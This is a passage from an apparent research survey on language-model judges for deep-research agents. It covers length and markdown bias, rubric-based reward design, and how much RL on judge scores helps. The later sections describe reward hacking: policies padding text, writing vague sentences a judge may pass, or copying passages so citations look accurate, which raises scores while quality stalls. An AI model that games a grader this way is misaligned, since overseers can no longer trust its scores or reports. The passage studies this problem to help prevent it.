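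A panel can't remove a bias that all its members share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models how responsive they were to users, then had people and three judges rate their answers. No judge rated models from its own company. The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. With 25 models, this is only suggestive evidence that judges have a common standard for a good assistant that people don't fully share. Adding another judge with the same standard would make the panel's scores more consistent without bringing them closer to human judgment.

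## Do judges reward length and formatting?

Many judges favour text with headings and lists, and some favour longer text even when the extra words add nothing. The scoring method also matters. When researchers padded research reports with irrelevant or repeated text, the padding earned no detectable extra credit under a detailed checklist. Longer reports often score higher, but this doesn't prove bias, because many of them also cover more. Long reports can also be harder to judge accurately, even for a judge with no preference about length.

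### Padding and reformatting tests

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on short answers. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. Other pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. The table shows how often each judge preferred the longer or formatted version minus how often it preferred the other, so zero means no overall preference.

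| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as high as 0.14, so GPT-4o and Claude may have no real preference about length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, which may have made them more appealing to the two Gemini judges. All five judges could also recognise when length was useful. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, each judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

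The judges' preference for formatting was stronger than their preference for length, and the two didn't go together. Claude, if anything, favoured text without filler, but it strongly favoured markdown. Some of this preference could be because markdown makes text easier to read, so Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

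*RubricAtlas* tested padding on actual research reports. It made 30 financial reports 40% longer, either by adding text from an unrelated kind of research or by duplicating paragraphs. Irrelevant text raised two judges' scores by 1.1 and 0.8 points out of 100, compared with regrading the unchanged reports, and duplicated text raised them by 0.5 and 0.0. All four confidence intervals include zero, but the test could not rule out effects smaller than about 3 points.

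The scoring method in *RubricAtlas* probably helped. A judge first selects the passages that answer each analytical question, then marks yes-or-no items using only those passages. The selection step removes most irrelevant text, and a repeated paragraph can't satisfy an item twice. But the test didn't include fluent, on-topic filler, which Soumik's expansions contained and a policy would be most likely to write.

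### Verbosity ratings

Contreras found that judges' ratings of verbosity followed word count much more closely than human ratings did. Across 25 models, the correlation was 0.87 for judges and 0.44 for people.

The judges were rating how wordy the answers were, so this doesn't show that they give longer answers better grades. A judge that notices wordiness might lower the grade because of it. The rating closest to a quality grade was responsiveness, which covers how well an answer adapts to the user and engages with the request. Over 2,500 answers, judges' responsiveness ratings correlated only weakly with length and formatting, with no correlation above 0.16.

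Even the gap between judges and people may be mostly noise. The judges rated all 2,500 answers, but people rated only 300, and the reliability of the human verbosity scores was just 0.31. The standard correction for unreliable ratings gives

$$\frac{0.44}{\sqrt{0.31}}\approx 0.79$$

which is close to the judges' 0.87.

### When longer reports are better

Longer reports by human experts also cover more. Among the expert reports behind *RubricAtlas*, the shortest third covered 50% of the analytical questions for their type of research and the longest third covered 63%. When the researchers deleted every passage that answered one question, the score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other, while scores for unrelated questions hardly changed.

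Among the research agents' reports, those twice as long scored about 6.4 points higher on average with the first judge and 4.0 points higher with the second. The larger difference roughly equals the entire range of quality in the earlier four-report example, so it matters whether the longer reports deserve those points. If length alone were responsible, adding 40% more text should have raised the first judge's scores by 3.1 points. Adding that much duplicated text raised them by 0.5, with a confidence interval that ends at 2.5, so at least part of the link must come from something other than length.

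Other scoring methods show no such link. *DEER*, which grades every report with the same rubric, found almost no correlation between length and quality scores over 800 reports. This doesn't rule out bias, because a bonus for length could cancel out a real loss of quality from padding. *DEER* also found little association within most of its 50 tasks, but with only 16 reports per task, chance would typically produce correlations of about 0.26 in either direction, so a modest bias would be hard to detect.

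Human scores help to show whether longer texts deserve the higher scores that models give them. In *MMReview* (2025), a test of automated peer review, models tended to score longer scientific manuscripts higher, and this rise didn't match human reviewers' judgments well. The pattern appeared both when the models read plain text and when they saw images of the pages. This is stronger evidence of bias than a correlation between length and score alone, although the longer manuscripts may have differed in other ways.

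Scores for commercial research agents suggest that extra length helps only up to a point. Fan and colleagues graded 100 reports from each of four agents on scales from 0 to 4. A higher redundancy score means less repetition.

| Agent | Mean length in tokens | Comprehensiveness | Redundancy score | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.65 | 3.15 | 2.93 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.57 | 3.52 | 3.28 |
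| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.80 | 3.50 | 3.54 |
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.16 | 3.71 | 3.07 |

Perplexity's short reports scored lowest for comprehensiveness. But Gemini's reports were the longest and scored lowest for overall quality, so this judge wasn't simply rewarding length. Qwen's lead is less certain, because some of the team work for Qwen's developer and the team tuned the judge's prompts on Qwen reports.

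### Accuracy on long reports

Judges are less accurate on long RealDeepResearch reports, but this drop doesn't appear in every part of LongJudgeBench. Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four equal groups by length and compared the accuracy of four strong judges.

| Dataset | Accuracy as length increases |
|---|---|
| RealDeepResearch reports | Generally falls |
| Scientific surveys | Generally falls |
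| Solutions checked against a known answer | Generally falls |
| DeepResearch Bench reports | Highest in the second-shortest group |
| Creative writing | No decline, and some judges improve |
| Medical reviews | No consistent pattern |

A decline doesn't necessarily mean that length caused the errors, because longer pairs may also be harder to tell apart in quality. In the scientific surveys, each topic had one survey by people, averaging 23,419 tokens, and three by automated systems, averaging 2,156, 42,429 and 47,028. Going by these averages, every pair in the shorter half includes the very short survey, which came from a simple baseline system and may be easy to recognise as worse. The longest quarter would consist mostly of pairs from the two systems with the longest surveys, which may be much closer in quality.

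The peak on DeepResearch Bench could be noise. Each length group has about 75 pairs, so the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points. All four judges had the same peak, but they judged the same pairs.

Long reports may also make scores less consistent. *Nomad* (2026), which describes a system that explores topics and writes reports, found that a judge's reasoning focused on different parts of a report in different runs, and that this became less predictable with very long reports. Its judge therefore grades one section at a time, reading the full report first and then the relevant section again. This keeps the context, but grading a ten-section report means reading the whole report ten times.

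### How coverage can hide a missing answer

A long report can look comprehensive without answering the question. In one LongJudgeBench case, a user wanted to use Gaussian, a chemistry program, to simulate an external electric field acting on a single-atom catalyst. The user didn't know how the molecule would be oriented, so the difficulty was choosing the field's direction. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and covered Gaussian's commands and another program, VASP, at length, but it had only a few sentences on the field's direction. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

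Criteria for comprehensiveness make overrating more likely, though one overrated answer doesn't show how often it happens. If a checklist contains only items that a report should include, extra text can raise the score and should never lower it. If each added paragraph has a 5% chance of satisfying a missing item worth 4 points out of 100, it adds 0.2 points on average, even if most of them are useless to the reader.

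RACE can penalise padding through its readability and instruction-following scores, but the penalty may be too small. With the weights from the earlier charging-station example, one extra point for comprehensiveness adds 0.30 to the weighted total, while one point less for readability subtracts only 0.15. A policy could therefore raise its total by making its reports broader, even if they became harder to read.

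Tables, headings and precise figures can also make a report seem deeper than it is, as in two of the errors described earlier that Liu and colleagues examined. DeepSeek-V3 preferred diagrams and code to the official specification, and the performance figures it praised came from a single blog. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred precise figures without references, even though it had flagged the report's citations as possibly fake.

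Judges rarely made errors about structure or length in that benchmark, but it matched reports for length, so such errors are probably more common when lengths vary. Among three judges whose errors were all classified automatically, DeepSeek-V3 made about 80% of the errors in this category.

### Controlling for formatting and length

Formatting bias is easier to fix than length bias. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging them, though in a long report this could remove headings and tables that readers need. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. None of Soumik's methods consistently reduced the preference for length.

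Comparing only reports of similar length stops a judge from simply choosing the longest. This can change which agent looks best. Claude had the highest average score in *RubricAtlas*, but in length-matched comparisons it won 52% of the time, while the runner-up, GLM, won 60%. But matching excludes comparisons between a short, incomplete report and a long, complete one, which matter most when a question needs a long answer. In training, a developer would also have to discard reports or generate more until the lengths matched.

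A length penalty keeps all the reports but lowers the scores of long ones. *CoRe* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites video search queries, uses one because the policy had learned to pad its queries with several possible meanings. Applied to a report's reward $r$, the main part of the penalty would give

$$r'=r\cdot\min\left(\frac{L_{\text{target}}}{L},\,1\right)^{\lambda}$$

where $L$ is the report's length, $L_{\text{target}}$ is the longest length without a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is. Suppose the target is 3,000 words and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A thorough report of 6,000 words that earned 0.90 would drop to 0.64, below a 3,000-word report that earned 0.65. If the question really needed 6,000 words, training would favour the worse answer. A separate target for each question would avoid this, but someone would have to know in advance how long a good answer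 should be.

Penalising unnecessary content would be better than penalising length. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) does this for small models that select a set of items. After an earlier reward led to padding, the researchers subtracted 0.05 for each surplus item, so that only the exact minimal answer could earn full marks. A correct answer isn't penalised for being long, but the method relies on a program that can identify exactly which items are necessary, and no such program exists for research reports.

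Regression estimates how much scores rise with length and subtracts that amount. If $\beta$ is the estimated rise in score per unit of log length, the adjusted score of report $i$ is

$$\tilde r_i=r_i-\beta\left(\log L_i-\overline{\log L}\right)$$

where the last term is the average log length of the reports being compared. With the first *RubricAtlas* judge, $\beta$ is 9.2, so a report twice as long as another loses 6.4 points relative to it. If the longer report earned those points by covering more, the adjustment takes away credit that it deserved.

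With human ratings, a developer can reduce this problem by removing only the part of the effect that people don't share. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a statistical model to estimate how much more or less a judge values features such as headings and lists than people do. In a test, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini's scores as simulated human ratings and added a penalty of 1 for lists to the judge's scores. The estimated effect fell by exactly 1, from −0.17 to −1.17. A simulation with a known bias is an easy test, and real use would require human ratings of long reports on questions that need long answers.

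A redundancy score measures repetition directly. Fan and colleagues split a report into paragraphs, have a judge score pairs of them for repetition, and average the scores. They compare pairs because judges often miss repetition when they read a whole report at once. The score doesn't penalise a long report that keeps adding new information, but it may penalise a useful summary for repeating earlier points.

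The number of pairs grows quickly with length, so Fan and colleagues stop at 30 pairs per report. A report with 40 paragraphs has 780 pairs. If one paragraph repeats another, a random sample of 30 pairs would include that pair only about 4% of the time. The score can detect widespread repetition but will usually miss an occasional repeated passage, and it works worst on the longest reports. It also can't detect irrelevant material that appears only once, such as most of the chemistry answer.

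A reward that grades each sentence for relevance could in principle penalize such content. A judge would label every sentence as material to the answer, supporting or non-essential, and the reward would be the average score across the report. With invented scores of 1 for a material sentence, 0.5 for a supporting one and 0 for a non-essential one, a report with 60 material, 30 supporting and 10 non-essential sentences would score 0.75. Removing the non-essential sentences would raise the score to 0.83.

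Such a reward would set no fixed limit on length, since 600 material sentences would earn the same average as 60. But ten would too, so a separate reward would have to encourage coverage. With these weights, the policy could also raise its score by cutting the background and qualifications that a difficult question needs. The accuracy of the labels would also depend on how well the judge understood the question. A judge that mistook general advice about Gaussian for an answer to the chemistry question could label most of that advice as material.

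## Does training on judge scores produce better reports?

In the studies below, training on judge scores raises research agents' benchmark results by about 4 to 11 points out of 100. Much of this gain remains when the test judge and the training judge come from different model families. But the main results are all scores from model judges, so they don't directly show that human readers would prefer the trained agents' reports.

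The cleanest way to measure the effect of the reward is to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Comparisons with the base model overstate the effect, because developers usually first train the model to imitate examples written by stronger models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. DR Tulu's base model averaged 31.9 on four benchmarks with web search, 54.5 after fine-tuning on about 16,000 examples, and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on judge scores therefore accounted for about a third of the total improvement.

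### Rubrics learned from human preferences

Experts can't write a rubric for every training question, but choosing between two reports takes them much less time. Lv and colleagues used these choices to train a model that writes rubrics. They collected 5,651 questions with two reports each. Human reviewers and a model had already removed the weaker reports, so the choices were often close. At least three of 16 experts read each pair, and the majority choice became the label. The guidelines suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair.

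The rubric generator is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. It writes eight rubrics for each question, and a larger Qwen3 judge uses each rubric to score the two reports. GRPO then trains the generator with the reward

$$R=R_{\text{pref}}+R_{\text{quality}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $R_{\text{pref}}$ is +1 if the rubric gives the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 otherwise. $R_{\text{quality}}$ is the judge's rating of the rubric, from 0 to 4. $R_{\text{format}}$ is −1 if a program can't read the rubric and 0 if it can.

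The next table shows how often each method picked the experts' preferred report on the held-out tenth of the data, about 565 pairs.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| Generator trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| GPT-5 comparing the reports without a rubric | 59.9% |
| Rubrics from GPT-5 with a prompt | 60.8% |
| Generator rewarded for the judge's opinion only | 61.5% |
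| Generator rewarded for expert preferences only | 64.8% |
| Generator with the full reward | 65.7% |

The expert preferences mattered most. Adding the other rewards to them gained only 0.9 points, or about five pairs.

The generator may have more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest. They consider 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed, its practical upper limit. That would be correct if the experts agreed perfectly on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. But if each expert had the same chance of a mistake on every pair, the majority label would be right about 92% of the time, and a perfect judge would match it that often. Another expert would match it about 78% of the time, well above the generator's 65.7%. The real limit is probably between 71% and 92%.

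To test the rubrics as a reward, the researchers trained Tongyi DeepResearch with several kinds and compared the resulting agents on *DeepResearch Bench*.

| Rubrics used in training | RACE score |
|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 41.8 |
| General rubric written by people | 42.9 |
| Rubrics from GPT-5 with a prompt | 43.4 |
| Generator trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 43.4 |
| Generator trained on expert preferences | 49.3 |

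With the multi-role workflow described earlier, training with the learned rubrics raised the agent's score by 7.5 points, compared with 1.6 for GPT-5's rubrics. The learned-rubric agent's points from the judge rose from about 72% of the reference report's total to 97%. With a simpler search-and-write workflow, the learned rubrics raised Tongyi's score from 40.5 to 45.2 and a general Qwen3 model's from 35.0 to 41.0.

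Surprisingly, rubrics only 5 points more accurate than GPT-5's produced almost five times the gain. A small advantage can accumulate over many updates, but the paper gives only one score for each setting, so some of the gap could come from variation between training runs.

### Rubrics revised during training

A rubric written before training can't anticipate everything the policy will discover or do wrong. Shao and colleagues therefore revise the rubric as training proceeds:

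1. Before training, a program searches the web for the question. GPT-4.1 uses the results to write initial criteria, which stay in use throughout. About 4,000 questions came with rubrics from an existing dataset, so they skip this step.
2. During training, the policy searches and writes eight answers to the question.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the searches behind them and the current rubric. It then proposes new criteria, usually no more than five, that separate the better answers from the worse ones.
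4. GPT-4.1-mini scores every answer on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. The program drops added criteria that no longer separate the answers, as described earlier, and keeps at most five of the rest.

The rubric writer has an advantage over the policy because it receives the results of eight separate research attempts. If only one attempt at the Lew Grade question identifies who took over his company, GPT-4.1 can make this fact a criterion, and the other seven answers lose credit for omitting it. New criteria can also penalise faults, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate.

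Searching also makes the criteria more specific. A language model classified 56% of the initial criteria and 52% of the added ones as stating a specific fact, compared with 22% of criteria written without search.

Shao and colleagues demonstrated the penalties by training a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code. The fixed rubric's only criterion was a mention of the first paper on the method, so it did not penalize the code. With evolving rubrics, GPT-4.1 added a criterion against irrelevant code, and the code became less common.

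Shao and colleagues later extended the run described earlier from 1,900 steps to 4,000, which took 70 days on 16 GPUs. They switched the citation reward back on for the last 650 steps because citation quality had fallen. The table compares the final model with the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 | +16.0 |
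| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 38.1 | 52.8 | +14.7 |
| ResearchQA (academic questions) | 68.5 | 75.7 | +7.2 |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 39.0 | 45.4 | +6.4 |

Better citations account for 11.3 points of the 16.0-point gain on ScholarQA-CS2, whose score is the average of two content measures and two citation measures. The citation reward targeted much the same qualities as those citation measures, so at least some of the 11.3 points probably came from it rather than from the rubrics. Removing this reward between steps 650 and 1,300 made no clear difference, but both versions had already trained with it for 650 steps.

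Revising the rubrics added up to 2 points on average compared with keeping the initial search-based ones, and the gap grew as training continued. Fixed rubrics helped little in a short run of 500 steps on scientific questions, where the average across the four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with search-based rubrics, 55.6 with rubrics written without search and 54.8 with a single general rubric. Even the search-based rubrics noticeably improved only the ScholarQA-CS2 score, and scores on the other three benchmarks fell by half a point on average. Longer training seems to matter for broader gains, since the main run had gained only 1.1 points on *DeepResearch Bench* after 1,000 steps but 6.4 after 4,000.

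Training may not require a strong judge. Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 training steps using Qwen3-8B, the policy's own base model, to write the new criteria and score the answers. The average score rose from 54.5 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 using the GPT models. The improvement therefore did not come only from knowledge passed on by a stronger judge.

Training reward is a poor way to compare progress between runs. A model that skipped supervised fine-tuning received higher rewards than the fine-tuned one but did much worse on the benchmarks. One explanation Shao and colleagues suggest is that when all the answers are poor, the judge may choose among them based on superficial features.

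### Rubrics built from evidence

A model that writes a rubric for an existing question has to guess what a good answer would contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by collecting the evidence first, then writing the question and its rubric together.

Each research question starts as a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. A language model retrieves documents on the topic, splits it into narrower questions, and repeats both steps to build a tree of up to three levels. It keeps a narrower question only if the documents can answer it. A tree about Lew Grade might split into his film financing and the loss of his company, and the loss of his company might split further into who took over and how. The model then works back up from the ends of the branches, combining selected parts into one research question and a list of criteria. A second model checks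 that the documents support the criteria and that the question asks for what the criteria require.

The dataset contains 9,064 questions with about seven criteria each. Around 58% of the criteria require facts from the documents, and the rest assess reasoning or synthesis. Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 200 examples and trained on the remaining questions for 140 steps, with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge. The rubric made up 50% of the reward, formatting and citations 20% each, and search use 10%. O-Researcher's reward also combines several components.

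Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score across three of the four benchmarks used from 60.8 to 68.3. Its score rose by 10.4 points on ResearchQA, 6.5 on ScholarQA-CS2 and 5.6 on DeepResearch Bench.

DeepRubric's average slightly exceeds the 68.2 that DR Tulu reached after 1,900 steps, but DR Tulu's final model averages 69.8 on the same benchmarks. DeepRubric's main advantage is that it needs less compute, using 750 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning compared with about 27,000 for the final DR Tulu model. DeepRubric searched a local document collection instead of the live web, which may explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison is the number of reports generated, which was about 72,000 for DeepRubric and 1.02 million for DR Tulu, or 14 times as many.

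To isolate the value of the evidence tree, Zhu, Wei and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed only the rubrics. They trained a model with each set of rubrics for 75 steps from the same starting point.

| Rubrics | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.8 |
| Written from the question after a search | 63.3 |
| Written from the question alone | 64.8 |
| Evidence tree, without the second model's revisions | 65.6 |
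| Evidence tree, with revisions | 67.1 |

The full method raised scores by 6.3 points, while training with rubrics written from the question alone raised them by 4.0. Some of that 4.0-point gain may come from the other parts of the reward, which stayed the same in every version. Without revisions, the tree beat question-only rubrics by just 0.8 points. The revisions don't seem to require a particularly strong model, since replacing GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek-V3.2 lowered the average by only 0.1.

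Search made the rubrics less effective here but helped in DR Tulu. The differences are small (1.5 and 1.1 points), so neither result shows whether a single search before writing the rubric is worthwhile.

A direct test of the rubrics gives clearer support for the tree. The researchers took 750 reports by their trained model and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. A judge with the tree-based rubric scored the original above the altered copy 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a search-based rubric. The judges in *Time to REFLECT* did much worse, but they had to notice a single error, which was sometimes tiny. A judge using the tree-based rubric can therefore detect some factual errors, but the test doesn't show whether the trained model makes fewer of them.

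### Training the writer and the judge together

A fixed judge may stop giving useful feedback as the policy improves. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SCORE, which trains one model to be both writer and judge.

As the judge, the model chooses several dimensions of quality for a question and gives each a weight. As the writer, it searches and writes eight reports with this rubric in view. It then scores the reports as the judge, and each report earns

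$$R=a\left(1+\sum_j w_j s_j\right)$$

where $a$ measures whether the report is valid or accurate, $s_j$ is its score on dimension $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that dimension. An invalid report with $a=0$ earns nothing, however well it does on the other dimensions.

The judge role has its own reward, which is higher when the eight reports reach similar conclusions, on the reasoning that a good rubric should produce reproducible reports. But all eight reports can make the same mistake, and a rubric that discourages unusual findings could also increase agreement. When the researchers trained only the judge role, it chose superficial rubrics that led to similar reports with weak citations. In the full method, GPT-5.2 limits this by adjusting the available dimensions every five steps.

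Zhu, Cai and colleagues trained two small models on questions from Reddit and tested them on *DeepResearch Bench* in two agent frameworks. They compared SCORE with ordinary GRPO and with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model and framework | Before | GRPO | DPO | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Open Deep Research | 27.0 | 23.4 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
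| Qwen2.5 7B, Open Deep Research | 31.9 | 32.7 | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPT Researcher | 28.9 | 17.0 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPT Researcher | 32.0 | 30.0 | 35.9 | 35.9 |

SCORE raised the score by 3.6 points on average, but in three of the four settings it beat DPO by only about half a point or less. Its lead over GRPO was larger, partly because GRPO lowered the score in three settings, which the paper attributes to training collapse. These results are therefore only weak evidence that training the judge improves reports. Citations were valid more often after SCORE training, but readability fell in all four settings.

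*Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) describes HOTE, a method in which a proposer creates research tasks, a solver works on them and a judge scores the results. Proposing more varied tasks improved results on three benchmarks. A smaller judge, with 30 billion parameters, made the trained agent moderately worse. Having a 235-billion-parameter judge reason at length before scoring barely changed the results but made training much slower. The paper therefore recommends a large open model without extended reasoning. Together with DR Tulu's test of Qwen3-8B, this suggests that a weaker judge reduces the gains but doesn't eliminate them.

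### Which gains survive an independent test

A testing judge that is similar to the training judge can overstate improvement, so the next table compares the two. Gains are averages over the tests described above, so their sizes aren't directly comparable between systems.

| System | Training judge | Test judge | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent by Lv and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +7.5 |
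| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini on two benchmarks, GPT on two | +11.1 |
| DeepRubric | Qwen3.5-35B | Gemini on two benchmarks, GPT on one | +7.5 |
| SCORE | The policy itself, guided by GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | +3.6 |

SCORE's gain fails this check because GPT-5.2 both shaped the training and graded the results. The gains for DeepRubric and for Lv and colleagues' agent pass it fully.

DR Tulu passes on the two benchmarks with Gemini judges. Shao and colleagues describe their test judges as different from the training judge, but ResearchQA uses the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, which wrote many of the training criteria. Even so, this overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the results much. DR Tulu gained an average of 11.2 points with Gemini judges and 11.0 with GPT judges. On ResearchQA, it gained less than DeepRubric, which was trained with a different judge. These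 comparisons are rough because the benchmarks and starting scores differ.

A judge from another model family can still reward the same qualities as the training rubric. Lv and colleagues' rubric generator targets completeness, depth, structure and clarity, which largely match the dimensions in RACE, whose criteria also come from a model. Their agent's 7.5-point gain is therefore good evidence that it improved on those dimensions, but weaker evidence that its reports became more useful.

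The most independent results come from tests with a judge from another family and criteria that don't come from a model alone. ScholarQA-CS2 and ResearchQA fit this description best, because Shao and colleagues report that people wrote or checked the criteria. Leaving out the citation measures, which resemble part of the training reward, still leaves clear gains in how much of the required content the reports covered:

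- DR Tulu's coverage on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 81.4 to 92.4.
- DeepRubric's coverage on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 78.4 to 86.4.
- DeepRubric's score on ResearchQA rose from 64.8 to 75.2.

About 8 to 11 points therefore remain after this stricter filter. That is probably too much to be judge noise, since GPT-4.1's average scores differed by less than 0.3 points when Shao and colleagues had it grade the same long answers twice. But these points mainly measure coverage, which is easier to reward than insight.

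Questions with known answers provide another check, because the judge only has to compare the agent's answer with the correct one. DR Tulu's average on three sets of short questions rose from 58.0 to 61.3 after reinforcement learning, even though it was trained only on long-form questions at this stage. Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, which requires navigating websites. The improvement suggests the agent got better at research as well as at writing what the judge prefers.

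Scores for larger systems are less informative about training. Besides the GPT-5.5 test described earlier, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* includes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro applies expert-written criteria and another that uses an automatic evaluator on the company's own benchmark. The GPT-5.5 and Gemini tests are useful for comparing rival products, but those products differ in their base models and search tools as well as their training, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the reward.

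Several of these studies used experts, but not to grade the trained agents' reports. Lv and colleagues had experts choose between reports used to train the rubric generator. For DR Tulu, medical experts supplied the facts for 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, but GPT-4.1 graded the answers. That test also compared DR Tulu with its original base model, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of supervised fine-tuning.

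RACE's average scores closely match those of experts, which offers some reassurance, but the match was measured on four commercial agents, not on agents trained on similar rubrics. A direct test would have experts compare reports written before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. With 100 questions, three experts per question and half an hour per report, this would take about 300 hours. The test could reliably detect a preference if experts chose the report written after training about two thirds of the time. Detecting smaller improvements would require more questions.

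## What happens when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes?

The policy's scores keep rising while its answers stop improving or get worse. In experiments on medical and science questions, a weak training judge increasingly gave credit that three stronger judges all did not give. A better training judge greatly reduced the problem, but with enough training a policy can learn to mislead strong judges too.

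### Quality, bias and noise

As noted earlier, Wang and colleagues treat a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$s(x,y)=q(x,y)+b(y)+\varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the true quality of answer $y$ to question $x$, $b$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average of $b$ rises during training while the average of $q$ stays flat or falls. The update depends only on the total score, so training raises whichever part is easiest to raise.

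Suppose a rubric for the Lew Grade question requires reports to explain how Grade lost control of his company. The policy explains the real events in 2% of its reports, and the judge passes 95% of those explanations. In another 20% of reports, the policy writes a vague sentence about Grade's declining influence, and the judge passes 30% of those sentences. With these invented numbers, the real explanation earns credit in 1.9% of reports and the vague sentence in 6%. Training therefore reinforces the vague sentence about three times as often, even though the judge usually rejects it.

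In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this idea on short mathematics problems. They multiplied how often the starting policy produced each type of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of their main runs, and each time it started with the type with the highest product. The type the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. The policy rarely produced such answers by itself, so the researchers first taught it to produce them.

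Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these, a false pass may be the only rewarded answer in a group of eight, which gives it an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.58 if six of the eight are rewarded. Research questions are also hard, but a rubric with many criteria gives most reports partial credit, so a single false pass should matter less.

Noise alone can't explain a fall in quality. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

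$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\bar q+(s-\bar s)\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\bar q$ and $\bar s$ are averages and $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. More noise makes this fraction smaller but never negative. When quality falls as the score rises, the likely cause is a bias that the policy has learned to trigger.

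### Earlier evidence from reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a policy's outputs can get worse when it is trained too long against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then trained policies to score well on the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, but their scores from the large model rose at first and later fell.

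For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting behaviour, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The score returns to its starting value at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far. Larger reward models allowed higher peaks. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fitted a new law using a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard. They also describe performance levelling off or falling once optimisation goes too far.

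In Gao and colleagues' tests, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited the damage but didn't raise the best quality the policy could reach.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, tested how much the quality of a prompted judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs otherwise used the same settings.

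Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions in its field. These grades never served as a reward. The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between their scores came from how they applied the criteria.

The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

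$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,X_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for question $i$. $N_{i,k}$ is 1 if the training judge passes the criterion now but failed it at the previous check, and $X_{i,k}$ is 1 if all three panel judges fail it. The example below applies this to the Lew Grade question.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, last check and now | Panel judges who pass it |
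|---|---|---|---|
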